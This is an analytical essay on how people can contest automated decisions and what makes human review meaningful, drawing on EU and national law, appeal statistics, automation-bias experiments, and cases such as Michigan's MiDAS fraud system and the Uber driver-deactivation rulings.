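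An institution can offer an appeal without letting people explain why they think the decision is wrong. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reports the European Commission's provisional view that Meta's system for challenging moderation decisions on Facebook and Instagram doesn't comply with the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. One of the Commission's objections was that users could appeal but apparently couldn't add an explanation or evidence.

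A law can specify these entitlements in different ways. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that the United States should have an individual right to contest AI decisions as well as regulation of whole systems. They describe four basic designs, which vary along two axes. One axis runs from rules, such as "reply within 21 days", to standards, such as "take suitable measures". The other runs from procedures, which set out the steps, to substantive rights, which concern what the person is entitled to.

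The cleaner needs rules about where to write and by when, since she can't know what a "suitable" delay would be. A standard works better for deciding how much weight to give a fact that nobody foresaw. She also needs some substantive protection, because an office could follow every step of a procedure and still refuse her because of the false £1,900.

### Notice

*Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) examines what people expect from a process for contesting algorithmic decisions. It draws on submissions to the Australian government's 2019 consultation on an AI ethics framework that included contestability as a principle. Of the 116 published submissions, 65 discussed contestability. These came mostly from academics and companies, so they don't represent the public. They described a sequence in which a person learns of the decision and that they can contest it,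 gets an explanation, asks for a review and receives a new decision. None described in any detail how the person would ask for the review.

Lyons and colleagues cite a survey by Sarah Myers West of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed a moderation decision. Many had trouble appealing, often because the platform gave no instructions, and some never got an answer.

The cleaner's letter should tell her that a system made the decision, that a caseworker will look at it again if she asks, how to ask, and what happens to her money in the meantime. The office should send this notice with every decision except a full award. Sending it only with refusals would keep other letters short, but someone awarded too little also has something to contest. In the United States, the Constitution can require this kind of notice. CISAC's *Challenging the Machine*, which concerns government AI systems,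 quotes the Supreme Court's requirement that notice be "reasonably calculated" to inform the people affected.

### The explanation owed: Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The leading EU case on explanations began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer known as CK a contract costing €10 a month. It refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) had found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered D&B to explain the logic of the assessment. D&B went to court, claiming that a trade secret protected it from having to say more, and lost in October 2019.

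D&B had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". A Viennese court that later considered the case said the information D&B supplied suggested that she *was* creditworthy. D&B added nothing after the 2019 ruling, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the company had explained enough. CK sued again. The Viennese court appointed an expert, who thought CK needed the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted D&B to hand over a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year, so that CK could check all this.

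In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a formula nor a description of every step of the calculation meets this requirement, and a system's complexity doesn't excuse the company from explaining its results. For a credit profile, the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

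The Court of Justice reasoned that the explanation exists mainly so that people can state their view and contest the decision, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it. It held that a company claiming a trade secret must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at risk was therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

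Explaining what different data would have changed the decision would help the cleaner. From "We would have paid you if your recorded earnings had been below £1,200", she would know exactly which record to check. This kind of explanation would help less if the problem were the rule. An applicant who learns that a different postcode would have got him a loan still doesn't know why the bank thinks postcodes should count. Lyons and colleagues also cite research suggesting that such explanations rarely give people enough to contest a decision in court, and they warn that an institution could word its explanations so that fewer people object. The office should therefore send the cleaner the earnings record with the explanation, and give anyone who disputes a rule the justification for it.

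It should do this in the refusal letter. More than five years passed between CK's first court victory and the judgment of 2025, which is too long to wait for a phone contract.

### The request and what happens in the meantime

An office can require people to give grounds for a review, or it can accept a ticked box next to "Please have someone look at this again". Requiring grounds discourages some hopeless requests and helps the reviewer know where to look. But it turns away people who can tell a result is wrong without knowing why, and they may need a reviewer most. The office should accept the ticked box and invite an explanation.

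Advisers and relatives should be able to ask for a review on someone's behalf. Several Australian submissions also proposed letting groups bring joint challenges, because a system may affect people as members of a group and because few can afford to go to court alone.

A short time limit lets the institution close its files, which matters when it has a fixed number of places to fill. It matters much less to a benefits office that can still pay a late claimant. A claimant who spends a month in hospital could miss a three-week deadline, so any short limit needs an exception for people with a good reason for being late.

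Some platforms penalise people for complaining too much. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* counts 1,654,304 suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints" on the largest platforms in the second half of 2025, about 1.5 million of them on YouTube. A platform that receives millions of complaints needs some defence against people who send thousands. But losing an appeal is not abuse, and an institution that punished people for losing would deter others who are unsure of their case, including some who are right.

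During the review, the institution can suspend the decision's effects for everyone who asks, suspend them only where waiting would do serious harm, or leave the decision in force. The cleaner is a new claimant, so suspending her refusal would mean paying her provisionally. The office could limit the risk of not recovering the money by paying only people who otherwise couldn't buy food or pay rent, and by reviewing their cases first. A platform can restore a removed recipe video during an appeal without harming anyone, but restoring a video that exposes someone's home address could cause the harm the rule was meant to prevent.

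### New evidence

Limiting reviewers to the original file makes review faster and gives applicants a reason to send everything the first time. This limit is fair in a competition where everyone had the same chance to submit the same documents. In most other cases it is a bad rule, because an automated system collects only the facts its designers thought to ask for.

Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* recommends that people be able to present legally relevant factors that the automated process left out. For example, if the law grants a disability benefit to people with a medical need, the reviewer has to consider whether the person has that need, and the facts the system used are only one way of showing it. The cleaner should be able to send payslips even if the online form had no place for them. If the office already holds tax records that would settle the matter, the reviewer should check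 them before asking her for anything.

### A fresh decision or a check

The reviewer can either decide afresh what the claimant is entitled to or do a deferential check, which covers only whether the system's decision was reasonable given the information it had. The two approaches give opposite results in the cleaner's case. The refusal passes the deferential check because the system had a record of £1,900 in earnings and correctly applied the £1,200 limit. A reviewer who decided afresh would look at what she earned and overturn the refusal.

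Checking a decision is quicker than remaking it, and gives reviewers fewer chances to spoil a correct one. It also keeps results more consistent. In its submission to the Australian consultation, National Australia Bank objected that when a human remakes a decision, another human might not reach the same result. Institutions should address this by giving all reviewers the same written rules and comparing how they decide a few identical files, rather than by limiting them to checks, because consistency doesn't help the cleaner if the decision is still wrong about her wages.

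The first human to consider a contested case should decide it afresh, not just check the machine's decision. The better argument for only checking is that courts often defer to officials on appeal. But courts do this because the law gave those officials the job of judging the case, and they have done so. When a machine has refused a claim, no official has judged it yet, so the reviewer has nobody to defer to. Deference can begin with the next appeal. Facts that only a machine recorded are an exception. Nobody can measure a car's past speed again, so the reviewer of a speeding fine has to check the camera and listen to the driver.

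A reviewer making a fresh decision doesn't always have to re-examine everything. If the cleaner disputes only her earnings, the reviewer can accept her age and address as recorded. But if she asks for another look without saying what she disputes, the reviewer has to go through the whole file.

In the earlier figures for the benefits office, reviewers spend 1,650 hours on 1,650 requests and correct 210 of the 300 wrongful refusals among them. Suppose these reviewers decide each case afresh, and that a check would take only 15 minutes per request but correct only 30% of wrongful refusals. Checking all the requests would take about 410 hours and correct 90 refusals. Checks would take less time per correction, under five hours instead of nearly eight, but they would leave 210 people still wrongly refused after asking for a review.

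The office could also do a quick check first and send a case for a fresh decision only if the check didn't lead to an award. The check would add 15 minutes to every case and save an hour on each one it settled, so it would save time overall only if it settled more than a quarter of the cases. It might well do so in an office that makes many obvious errors, such as counting wages twice.

### Whether the reviewer may use the same system

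Running the system again on the same data will normally produce the same refusal, which can look like confirmation but adds no evidence. Running it on *corrected* data is more useful. If the office enters £950 and the system would now pay the cleaner, the reviewer has found the cause of the refusal and can award the benefit within minutes. If the result is still a refusal, the reviewer has to work out why, since the system could be wrong about something else. A sensible rule would let reviewers use a new result as a reason to pay but not as a reason to refuse. Reviewers should also settle the disputed facts before they see the result, because people readily defer to machines.

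Lyons and colleagues discuss a proposal by the legal scholar Marco Almada for an independent algorithm that reviews decisions automatically. It could check whether the first system followed its rules without revealing trade secrets. This would suit large numbers of small disputes, but the cleaner's refusal would pass such a check, and two systems built on the same faulty wage records could make the same mistake.

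Many of the Australian submissions adopted the existing appeal procedures for human decisions, and a number insisted on a human reviewer. One asserted a right to "a final determination made by a person". The paper offers several possible explanations. Human review may be the best method, or people may want it because they distrust algorithms, think it respects human dignity, favour what they are used to, or can't imagine anything else. The paper also suggests a degree of "humanity-fetishism", a tendency to treat human decision-makers as special. The submissions don't show which explanation is correct, because nobody asked their writers to choose between a human reviewer and a good automated one.

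People want human review for different reasons, which call for different designs. Someone who wants a human because machines make mistakes might accept an automated reviewer that made fewer, but someone who wants a person to answer for the decision would not. An institution can serve both by offering a quick automated correction first, then human review for anyone who doesn't accept it.

### Reasons and similar cases

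If the reviewer upholds the refusal, the claimant should receive reasons that respond to what she said. "We have reconsidered your case and our decision is unchanged" would leave her unable to tell whether anyone had opened her payslips. If the reviewer overturns the refusal, one sentence is enough for her, but the reviewer should also record for the office whether the cause was a false record, a missing document, a mistaken rule or something the system couldn't take into account.

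This record lets the office find people with the same problem. Suppose the payroll firm's double reports caused 600 of the 3,000 wrongful refusals. If a tenth of those 600 people asked for review and reviewers corrected 70% of their cases, the office would correct 42 refusals. A search for every claimant with two identical wage reports could find all 600.

An appeal can correct one decision while the institution leaves the underlying fault in place, as happened with robodebt, Australia's scheme for recovering supposed welfare overpayments. Lyons and colleagues describe how an automated system matched welfare payments with tax returns over four years and sent out debt notices that pressed people to prove they owed nothing, although the law required the government to prove the debt. A tribunal overturned some debts on appeal because of faults in the system as a whole, but the government kept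 using it. The government conceded that the scheme was unlawful and agreed to refund the money only after a class action, and many people had never contested their notices. Lyons and colleagues also cite the AI Now Institute's finding that governments have pointed to the existence of appeals "to resist oversight and reform".

An office that finds a shared cause can either write to everyone affected and invite them to apply again, or correct their cases itself. Writing is better when the office needs information that only the claimant has. When its own records show the mistake, as with double wage reports, it is better to correct the cases directly, because people who ignore the letter would otherwise be left out. The search may also find people the system overpaid. The office shouldn't demand that money back automatically, because each demand would be a new adverse decision about someone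 who hasn't been heard.

### Four review laws

Britain, the EU, Brazil and the Cayman Islands have made different choices about who must reconsider a decision and how soon.

The DSA's Article 20 covers moderation decisions by online platforms, whether a machine or a person made them. Platforms must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after a decision, and they may not resolve complaints solely by automated means. Qualified staff must supervise the process, but a person doesn't have to decide each complaint. A platform must also reverse its decision if the complaint shows that the decision was unjustified.

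Brazil's data protection law of 2018 originally gave people the right to have automated decisions reviewed by a "natural person", meaning a human being. The government removed those words before the law took effect. Congress tried to restore the requirement in 2019, but the president vetoed it, arguing that human review would make many companies' business models unworkable, particularly those of start-ups. Brazilians can still ask for a review, but a company may have a machine carry it out.

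The Cayman Islands Ombudsman's *Rights in relation to automated decision making* sets out the most exact timetable. An organisation must tell people as soon as practicable that it made a significant decision about them solely by automated means. They then have 21 days to require it to reconsider on a different basis, and token human involvement doesn't count. The organisation has another 21 days to reply, with no extension and no fee, but it only has to explain what steps it intends to take. The cleaner could therefore wait six weeks after her refusal for a reply, and the review may still not have started.

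| | Must a human take part in the review? | Time to ask | What the institution must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Yes, if the person asks for human intervention | Not fixed in the list of safeguards | Inform the person, accept representations and allow a challenge |
| EU, DSA Article 20 | Yes, at least as supervision | At least six months | Decide in a timely way and reverse unjustified decisions |
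| Brazil, data protection law | No | Not specified | Review the decision |
| Cayman Islands | Yes, beyond a token role | 21 days | Explain within 21 days what steps it will take |

None of the four expressly requires the reviewer to decide afresh, and that omission probably affects the cleaner's chances more than any deadline. A legislature could combine the better parts by giving people six months to request a review, requiring a person to decide afresh, and setting a deadline for that decision.

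### What appeal figures show

The best figures on how often people contest decisions come from American health insurance. Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that provide public Medicare cover to older and disabled people, often require approval before treatment. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests that year. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of those they reconsidered. The figures cover decisions by people as well as software, so they don't show how often automated decisions in particular are appealed or overturned.

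In 2025, the largest Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 67% of the standard denials that people appealed, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). Insurers overturned 47% in Medicaid managed care, which serves people on low incomes, and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. These figures cover fewer insurers than the earlier ones and leave out urgent requests, so they don't show that Medicare Advantage appeals became less successful. Insurers also didn't have to report what share of denials people appealed.

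Insurers overturned about 80% of the denials that people appealed in 2024, but the share of all denials that were wrong may be different, because people choose which denials to appeal and may choose the ones they can win. Out of every 100 denials, insurers overturned about 9 and upheld about 2 on appeal, and nobody appealed the other 88 or 89. If everyone had appealed, insurers might have overturned anywhere from 9 to 98 of the 100, and the appeal figures alone can't narrow this range.

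Reviewing a random sample of denials can show how many wrongful ones are never corrected. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) had doctors and coding experts examine 250 denied requests for approval from a week in June 2019, and 13% met Medicare's coverage rules. That year, people appealed 7.5% of denials. Insurers overturned more than eight in ten of those, or about 6 of every 100 denials. So even if every overturned denial was wrongful, roughly half of the 13 wrongful denials in every 100 stayed in place.

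An overturned denial may also have been reasonable when the insurer made it because, as KFF notes, the doctor may have left out a document and supplied it on appeal. But HHS OIG found cases in which insurers asked for more documents when the records they already had were sufficient.

Overturn rates differ a lot between kinds of care. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) looked at requests in June 2024 to admit patients to skilled nursing facilities, which help people recover after a hospital stay. People appealed 18% of the denials, and insurers overturned 95% of those. For long-term care hospitals, the same 19 insurers overturned only 36% of appealed denials, according to HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*. A 95% overturn rate is a strong reason to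 examine the denials nobody appealed, because it means that insurers either decide badly at first or ask for the wrong information.

Platforms handle far more appeals. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users challenged 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems and that platforms reversed 30% of them. For the second half of 2025, Maynard calculates from platforms' reports that they reversed 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome. TikTok reversed 46.2% and YouTube 9.6%. YouTube's rate may be lower because it makes better initial decisions, reviews complaints less generously or receives more hopeless ones.

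TikTok's figures also show why it is hard to compare an accuracy claim with an appeal rate. Its automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content in the EU without human review in that period, and Social Media Today quotes the company as saying that 97.6% of its automated decisions were "confirmed as correct". Drecksler (2026), in *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*, puts its removals in the following half-year at about 104 million. A 2.4% error rate on that many removals would mean about 2.5 million mistakes, yet TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions after complaints in the second half of 2025. The figures may be consistent, since the periods differ and complaints may concern more than removed uploads, but they aren't enough to calculate TikTok's error rate.

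Very few people take a complaint beyond the platform to an outside body. Appeals Centre Europe is an independent body that hears disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube (*Transparency Report*, 2026). Courthouse News reports that it received more than 24,000 complaints in the year to March 2026. Maynard finds that all such bodies together received about one dispute for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided. They ruled against the platform in 85.5% of the disputes they decided. As with the insurers, we can't tell from this rate how they would have ruled on the complaints that never reached them.

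### Which change corrects the most errors

Review corrects *W* × *a* × *c* errors, where *W* is the number of wrongful decisions, *a* is the share of them that people contest, and *c* is the share of those that reviewers correct. At the benefits office, that is 3,000 × 10% × 70% = 210. Doubling *a* or *c* would double the number corrected, but *c* is already 70% and can't double, whereas *a* could rise tenfold. Similarly, Medicare Advantage insurers already overturn four-fifths of the denials they reconsider, so more generous reviewers could change only the remaining fifth, while nearly nine-tenths of all denials are never reviewed.

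Here is what different changes would do at the office, each made on its own:

| Change | Errors corrected after the decision | Wrongful refusals left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 210 | 2,790 |
| Reviewers correct every wrongful refusal they see | 300 | 2,700 |
| 20% of wrongly refused people ask for review | 420 | 2,580 |
| 50% of wrongly refused people ask for review | 1,050 | 1,950 |
| The system makes 10% fewer wrongful refusals | 189 | 2,511 |
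| The office also corrects all 600 double wage reports | 768 | 2,232 |

Making the system slightly more accurate leaves fewer people wrongly refused than doubling the share who ask for review. It also reduces the number of errors that review corrects, because there are fewer to find, so an office that judged its review team by how many refusals it overturned would miss the benefit. Searching for similar cases leaves even fewer people wrongly refused, and it takes little work once a reviewer has found the cause of an error.

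The office can also have a caseworker review every refusal, contested or not, which raises *a* to 100%. Reviewing the 28,350 uncontested refusals would take 28,350 hours. If reviewers still corrected 70% of the wrongful ones, they would correct another 1,890. That is 15 hours per correction, compared with nearly 8 for contested refusals, because wrongly refused people are twice as likely to request a review as rightly refused people.

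If finding one wrongful refusal takes 15 hours of a caseworker's time at £30 an hour, it costs £450, which is worth spending when the refusal would deprive someone of £400 a month for a year. But reviewers would also approve payments to some people who don't qualify. Reviewing refusals without waiting for a request is therefore worthwhile only if leaving an entitled person without an income is clearly worse than making a wrongful payment, as it surely is when the claimant has no savings. Spending £450 to find one mistaken £40 parking fine would be absurd, so the authority should wait for drivers to contest their fines.

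Automatic review also makes more sense when the people affected are unlikely to ask for it, for instance because they are ill, afraid of the institution or unable to see what went wrong. Medicare Advantage has a limited version, in which a case goes automatically to an independent reviewer if the insurer upholds its denial on appeal. KFF reports that the HHS inspector general has suggested this may lead insurers to reconsider appeals more carefully. But the patient or doctor still has to make the first appeal, and most never do.

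An office that can't review every refusal should have caseworkers decide a random sample of uncontested refusals afresh, to learn how many are wrong and which kinds are wrong most often. It can then use the results to choose which other refusals to review. If caseworkers find that three in ten refusals are wrong in a particular group, such as people with two employers, reviewing the whole group would take fewer than five hours for each correction. People wrongly refused would then get their money even if they never opened the refusal letter.

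## Checking that a human really decided, and putting breaches right

Every estimate of what caseworkers could correct assumed that they read the files. A caseworker who glances at the system's refusal and clicks "confirm" has changed nothing for the claimant. The office may record that click as the human decision a prohibition requires, as the alternative it promised to someone who opted out, or as the review of a contested refusal, but the click fulfils none of these duties.

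### Five things an institution has to prove

Human involvement is meaningful when an official has the authority, information, time and competence to reach a different result from the system's, and actually considers the case. The institution can provide the first four, but only the official can consider the case. Because nobody can observe her thinking, the evidence that she did so has to be indirect.

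| Element | A record that supports it | A record that proves little |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Cases where she departed from the machine's output, the new result took effect and nobody penalised her | A job description that lets her override the system |
| Information | A log of the original documents she opened, including what the person sent in | A summary written by the system |
| Time | The minutes she spent on each case, compared with how long a careful reading takes | A monthly total of cases closed |
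| Competence | Her results on test files with known answers | A certificate for attending a course |
| Consideration | Her own reasons, which mention facts from this case and answer what the person said | A ticked box next to "I have considered this case" |

An official's signature can be worthless if she lacks even one of the things she needs to make a decision. Even with full authority and enough time, she can't correct a false record if she never sees the document that contradicts it. Records that look too uniform are also suspect, because if 400 files contain the same three sentences of reasons, somebody pasted them in.

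### Why a rule requiring oversight can make things worse

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other official documents from around the world. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining the word precisely. All 41 rely on people being able to catch a machine's mistakes, and Green concludes from the research that people mostly can't do this reliably.

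Checking an automated system's predictions is hard partly because agencies buy the system for predicting better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot its bad predictions. Judging whether someone else's prediction is sound can be harder than making one. The usual remedies are to train staff and to give them explanations of the system's recommendations. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it, and in several experiments explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more.

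Green also argues that these policies do harm because they make faulty systems look safe. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the system blamed the officers who had followed it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective was careless, but the chief and the companies had chosen to give detectives such a system, and the rule that a human must check each match let them blame someone else.

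This is a strong case against letting an institution use a system merely because a human will be watching it, but a weaker one against human involvement as such, because Green judges oversight mainly by whether it improves results. A claimant may also want somebody to answer for the decision. An official can do that without forecasting better than the machine, but an official who never considered the case can neither answer for the decision nor improve it.

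### What the experiments found

Green's evidence dates from before 2022 and mostly concerns risk scores, but newer experiments with language models have had similar results. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025), describes an experiment in which 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI were given six written cases. All could consult a language model's advice, but for a randomly chosen half, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the others, even though they were free to ignore the advice and knew that such models make mistakes.

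In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose between equally qualified job applicants of different races. Participants chose white and non-white applicants about equally often when they had no AI recommendations or unbiased ones, but they followed severely biased recommendations about 90% of the time. Having a human make each choice therefore removed little of the bias. The participants had no real vacancy to fill, so recruiters who must work with the person they hire may take more care.

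However, people don't simply obey machines. In three experiments with Dutch participants, published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found no sign that people trusted an algorithm more than a human expert giving the same advice. In one experiment, 904 participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the person concerned, a pattern called selective adherence. The researchers didn't find this pattern among 1,345 civil servants tested shortly after a scandal over discriminatory algorithms in the Dutch childcare benefits system. The scandal may have made the civil servants more cautious, in which case that caution could fade.

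Selective adherence is hard to detect from the total number of overrides. American judges regularly depart from risk scores, so they are not simply rubber-stamping them, but Green reports that they often do so to detain people whom the tool would release, and that they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Police in London instead trusted live facial recognition too much, judging its matches to be correct about three times as often as they were.

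Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did much better. They use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault made the tool show wrong scores for some families, and Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. Staff could compare the score with the allegation and the family's records. The judges had other information too, but they also had a reason to err towards detention, because the public notices when a released defendant commits a crime and rarely notices when a detained defendant would have done no harm.

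In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a review of 106 experiments that helps to explain the mixed record. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat the better of the two when people were better than the AI at the task, and to fall short of it when they were worse. In the hypothetical benefits office, the system makes fewer wrongful refusals than the caseworkers, so human reviewers will probably help only if they have information that the system lacks, such as the claimant's payslips.

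### Michigan's fraud system

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in 2013. Charette reports in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* that the agency spent about $44 million on it and meant to save money by cutting more than 400 workers, about a third of its staff. The old system required a human to review fraud accusations, but MiDAS could accuse a claimant, find her guilty and impose a penalty without anyone looking at the case.

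Suspected fraud rose fivefold. The agency could add a penalty of four times the disputed amount and take the money from people's wages and tax refunds. Its income from fraud cases grew from about $3 million to more than $69 million in little over a year. The wording of the questions in its notices made it easy for innocent people to incriminate themselves. Some of the accused had never received any unemployment benefit.

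Grant Bauserman collected unemployment benefits from September 2013 to March 2014. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the agency told him in December 2014 that he had been ineligible, had intentionally misled it and owed $19,910. He protested on time through its website, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015, before anyone had dealt with his protest. In September 2015, after reviewing what he had sent, it accepted that he had been eligible all along and had concealed nothing.

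The agency stopped automatic findings of fraud in August 2015. A figure of 93% for the system's error rate still circulates, but it comes from an early check of only some of the cases, as Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) made clear. The full results are in Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), which covers 62,784 penalties that nobody had appealed:

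| How the agency had found fraud | Cases | Share reversed | Reversed, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

The table doesn't establish that investigators halved the error rate. The agency may have referred different kinds of cases to them, and it counted only cases that ended in a penalty, so the table leaves out anyone an investigator cleared at the time. Investigators may have helped more or less than the table suggests. Even so, about 9,900 cases passed through a process involving a human and still ended in a false finding of fraud.

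Many of these mistakes arose because employers reported wages by the quarter and the agency spread them evenly over the weeks. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other eight, would appear to have earned $500 every week and hidden $4,000 of earnings while claiming. An investigator who looked only at the averaged figures would have made the same mistake. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), released partway through the review of cases that had involved staff, attributed 72% of the reversals to this use of quarterly wages.

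According to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, most of the reversed fraud findings involved people who had received benefits they weren't owed but hadn't intended to defraud anyone. Fraud requires intent, and MiDAS had treated a mismatch between two records as proof of intent. An official needs to hear from the person to judge whether they lied or misread a form.

Appeals exposed very little of this. The agency counted 4,955 fraud cases resolved on appeal, about 7% of the total.

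### Uber and Ola in the Amsterdam Court of Appeal

Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. The drivers asked for the data and reasoning behind the decisions, which the GDPR entitled them to if the decisions were solely automated. Unlike Michigan's agency, Uber said that people had made the decisions, with employees on a risk team in Kraków investigating each case by hand after the software flagged it.

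A lower court accepted this, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned its decision on 4 April 2023. The barrister Turner (2023) quotes the appeal court's finding that Uber's reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act". According to WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*, Uber had not heard the drivers or had any personal contact with them. The court also could not point to any case in which the risk team had spoken to a driver after a temporary block and then used that conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent.

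The court found only that Uber hadn't proved that the employees in Kraków did much. Placing the burden of proof on Uber seems right, because a driver in London can't find out what someone in Kraków read before closing his account. An institution that relies on human involvement should therefore keep evidence of it from the start. The same dispute has come up again over the fine that the Dutch data protection authority imposed on Uber in 2026. Uber insists that it never automated permanent deactivations, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber*.

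The court decided two related cases on the same day, one on other data held by Uber and one on Ola's fraud scores and earning profiles. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) analyses all three cases. The companies had to disclose which factors their systems used and roughly how much each counted, in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons for a decision. They could protect some trade secrets but couldn't use them to withhold everything. The court refused one driver's request.

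The drivers won, but Metikoš regrets that the court limited this right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. The Austrian regulator had earlier applied it to a decision that wasn't fully automated. Under the Dutch court's reading, a company that adds a real but brief human check can avoid the duty to explain an algorithm that still largely determined the decision. Whether the human's part was meaningful therefore determines both whether the ban applied and whether a driver can learn how the system judged him.

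The drivers won, but they didn't get their explanation promptly. In October 2023 a court in Amsterdam found that Uber still hadn't complied in the case of two drivers, from Britain and Portugal. The drivers' union, ADCU, reports in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties* that Uber would owe a further €4,000 for every day of delay. The judge, quoted by Personnel Today, thought Uber might be deliberately withholding information to protect its "business and revenue model".

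### What the EU's AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates human oversight directly instead of using it only to decide whether a decision counts as automated. Its strictest duties cover "high-risk" systems, which include many used for hiring, credit scoring, education and public benefits. Article 14 requires the companies that build these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely by their biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for the police and border authorities.

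Article 26 requires institutions that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The institutions must also monitor how the systems perform and keep any automatic logs under their control for at least six months.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Until these duties apply, people like the Uber drivers have to rely on the GDPR.

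Together, the two articles cover authority, competence and information. Neither expressly requires a minimum time for each case, though an overseer with forty seconds per file would hardly have the necessary support. The requirement to make people aware of automation bias is reasonable but probably weak, since the doctors in Pakistan had training and still followed bad advice. The logs may be more useful than the warnings if the institution also records what the human did, because a log of the system's outputs can't establish whether anyone opened the file.

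### Proof before use

Green would reverse the order in which governments usually proceed. An agency would first have to explain in writing why a system suits the decision at all, and then produce evidence that its staff can oversee it. Researchers would test the system with members of the public in a laboratory, where experiments are quick and cheap, and then with the officials who would use it. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report before the system went live. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar rule that city departments may not use surveillance technology until the council has debated and approved it. Monitoring would continue after approval, because officials' habits change.

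A system's role would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the system is. A trustworthy system could make most decisions that need little discretion. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the system is untrustworthy, humans alone should make it. In cases between these two, humans would decide, and the agency could let them use the system only if tests showed that it improved their decisions.

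The AI Act doesn't go this far. A benefits office could satisfy Article 26 by appointing trained caseworkers with the power to override the system, without first measuring how many wrongful refusals they catch. Under Green's proposal, it would have to measure this before using the system. Small institutions may lack the staff to run such experiments, though towns using the same software could share the results. Experiments may also overstate how many errors officials catch, because officials who know that researchers are watching, and who have ten files instead of sixty, will probably read more carefully than they normally do.

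An office that fails such a test need not give up its system, but it can no longer count its caseworkers' signatures as human decisions. If no prohibition applies, it could admit that the system decides and offer claimants an opt-out or a review. That would be better for claimants than a human check that doesn't work, because they would at least know they could ask for one of these. The office would then have to test its reviewers too.

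### Tests an auditor can run

The quickest test is how long staff spent on each case. Suppose an auditor asks experienced caseworkers to read 20 of the office's refusal files carefully, and no file takes less than 12 minutes. If the log shows that staff confirmed 40% of refusals in under two minutes each, they can't have considered those cases, whatever they say in interviews. Long times prove less, since a file can be open on a screen while nobody is reading it.

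Managers like to quote the rate of disagreement, which is the share of cases in which the human departs from the machine. Some European regulators treat constant agreement as a sign that a decision is really automated. This is sensible, but a low rate of disagreement proves nothing by itself. If a system is wrong in one case in 200, a perfect reviewer would disagree with it only 0.5% of the time. If the system were wrong in one case in ten, a reviewer with the same rate would miss nearly all the errors. Charette mentions an automated system for rating American veterans' disabilities, where staff overrode only 2% of 1.4 million ratings. This was a bad sign only because the system gave much higher ratings than human raters would have.

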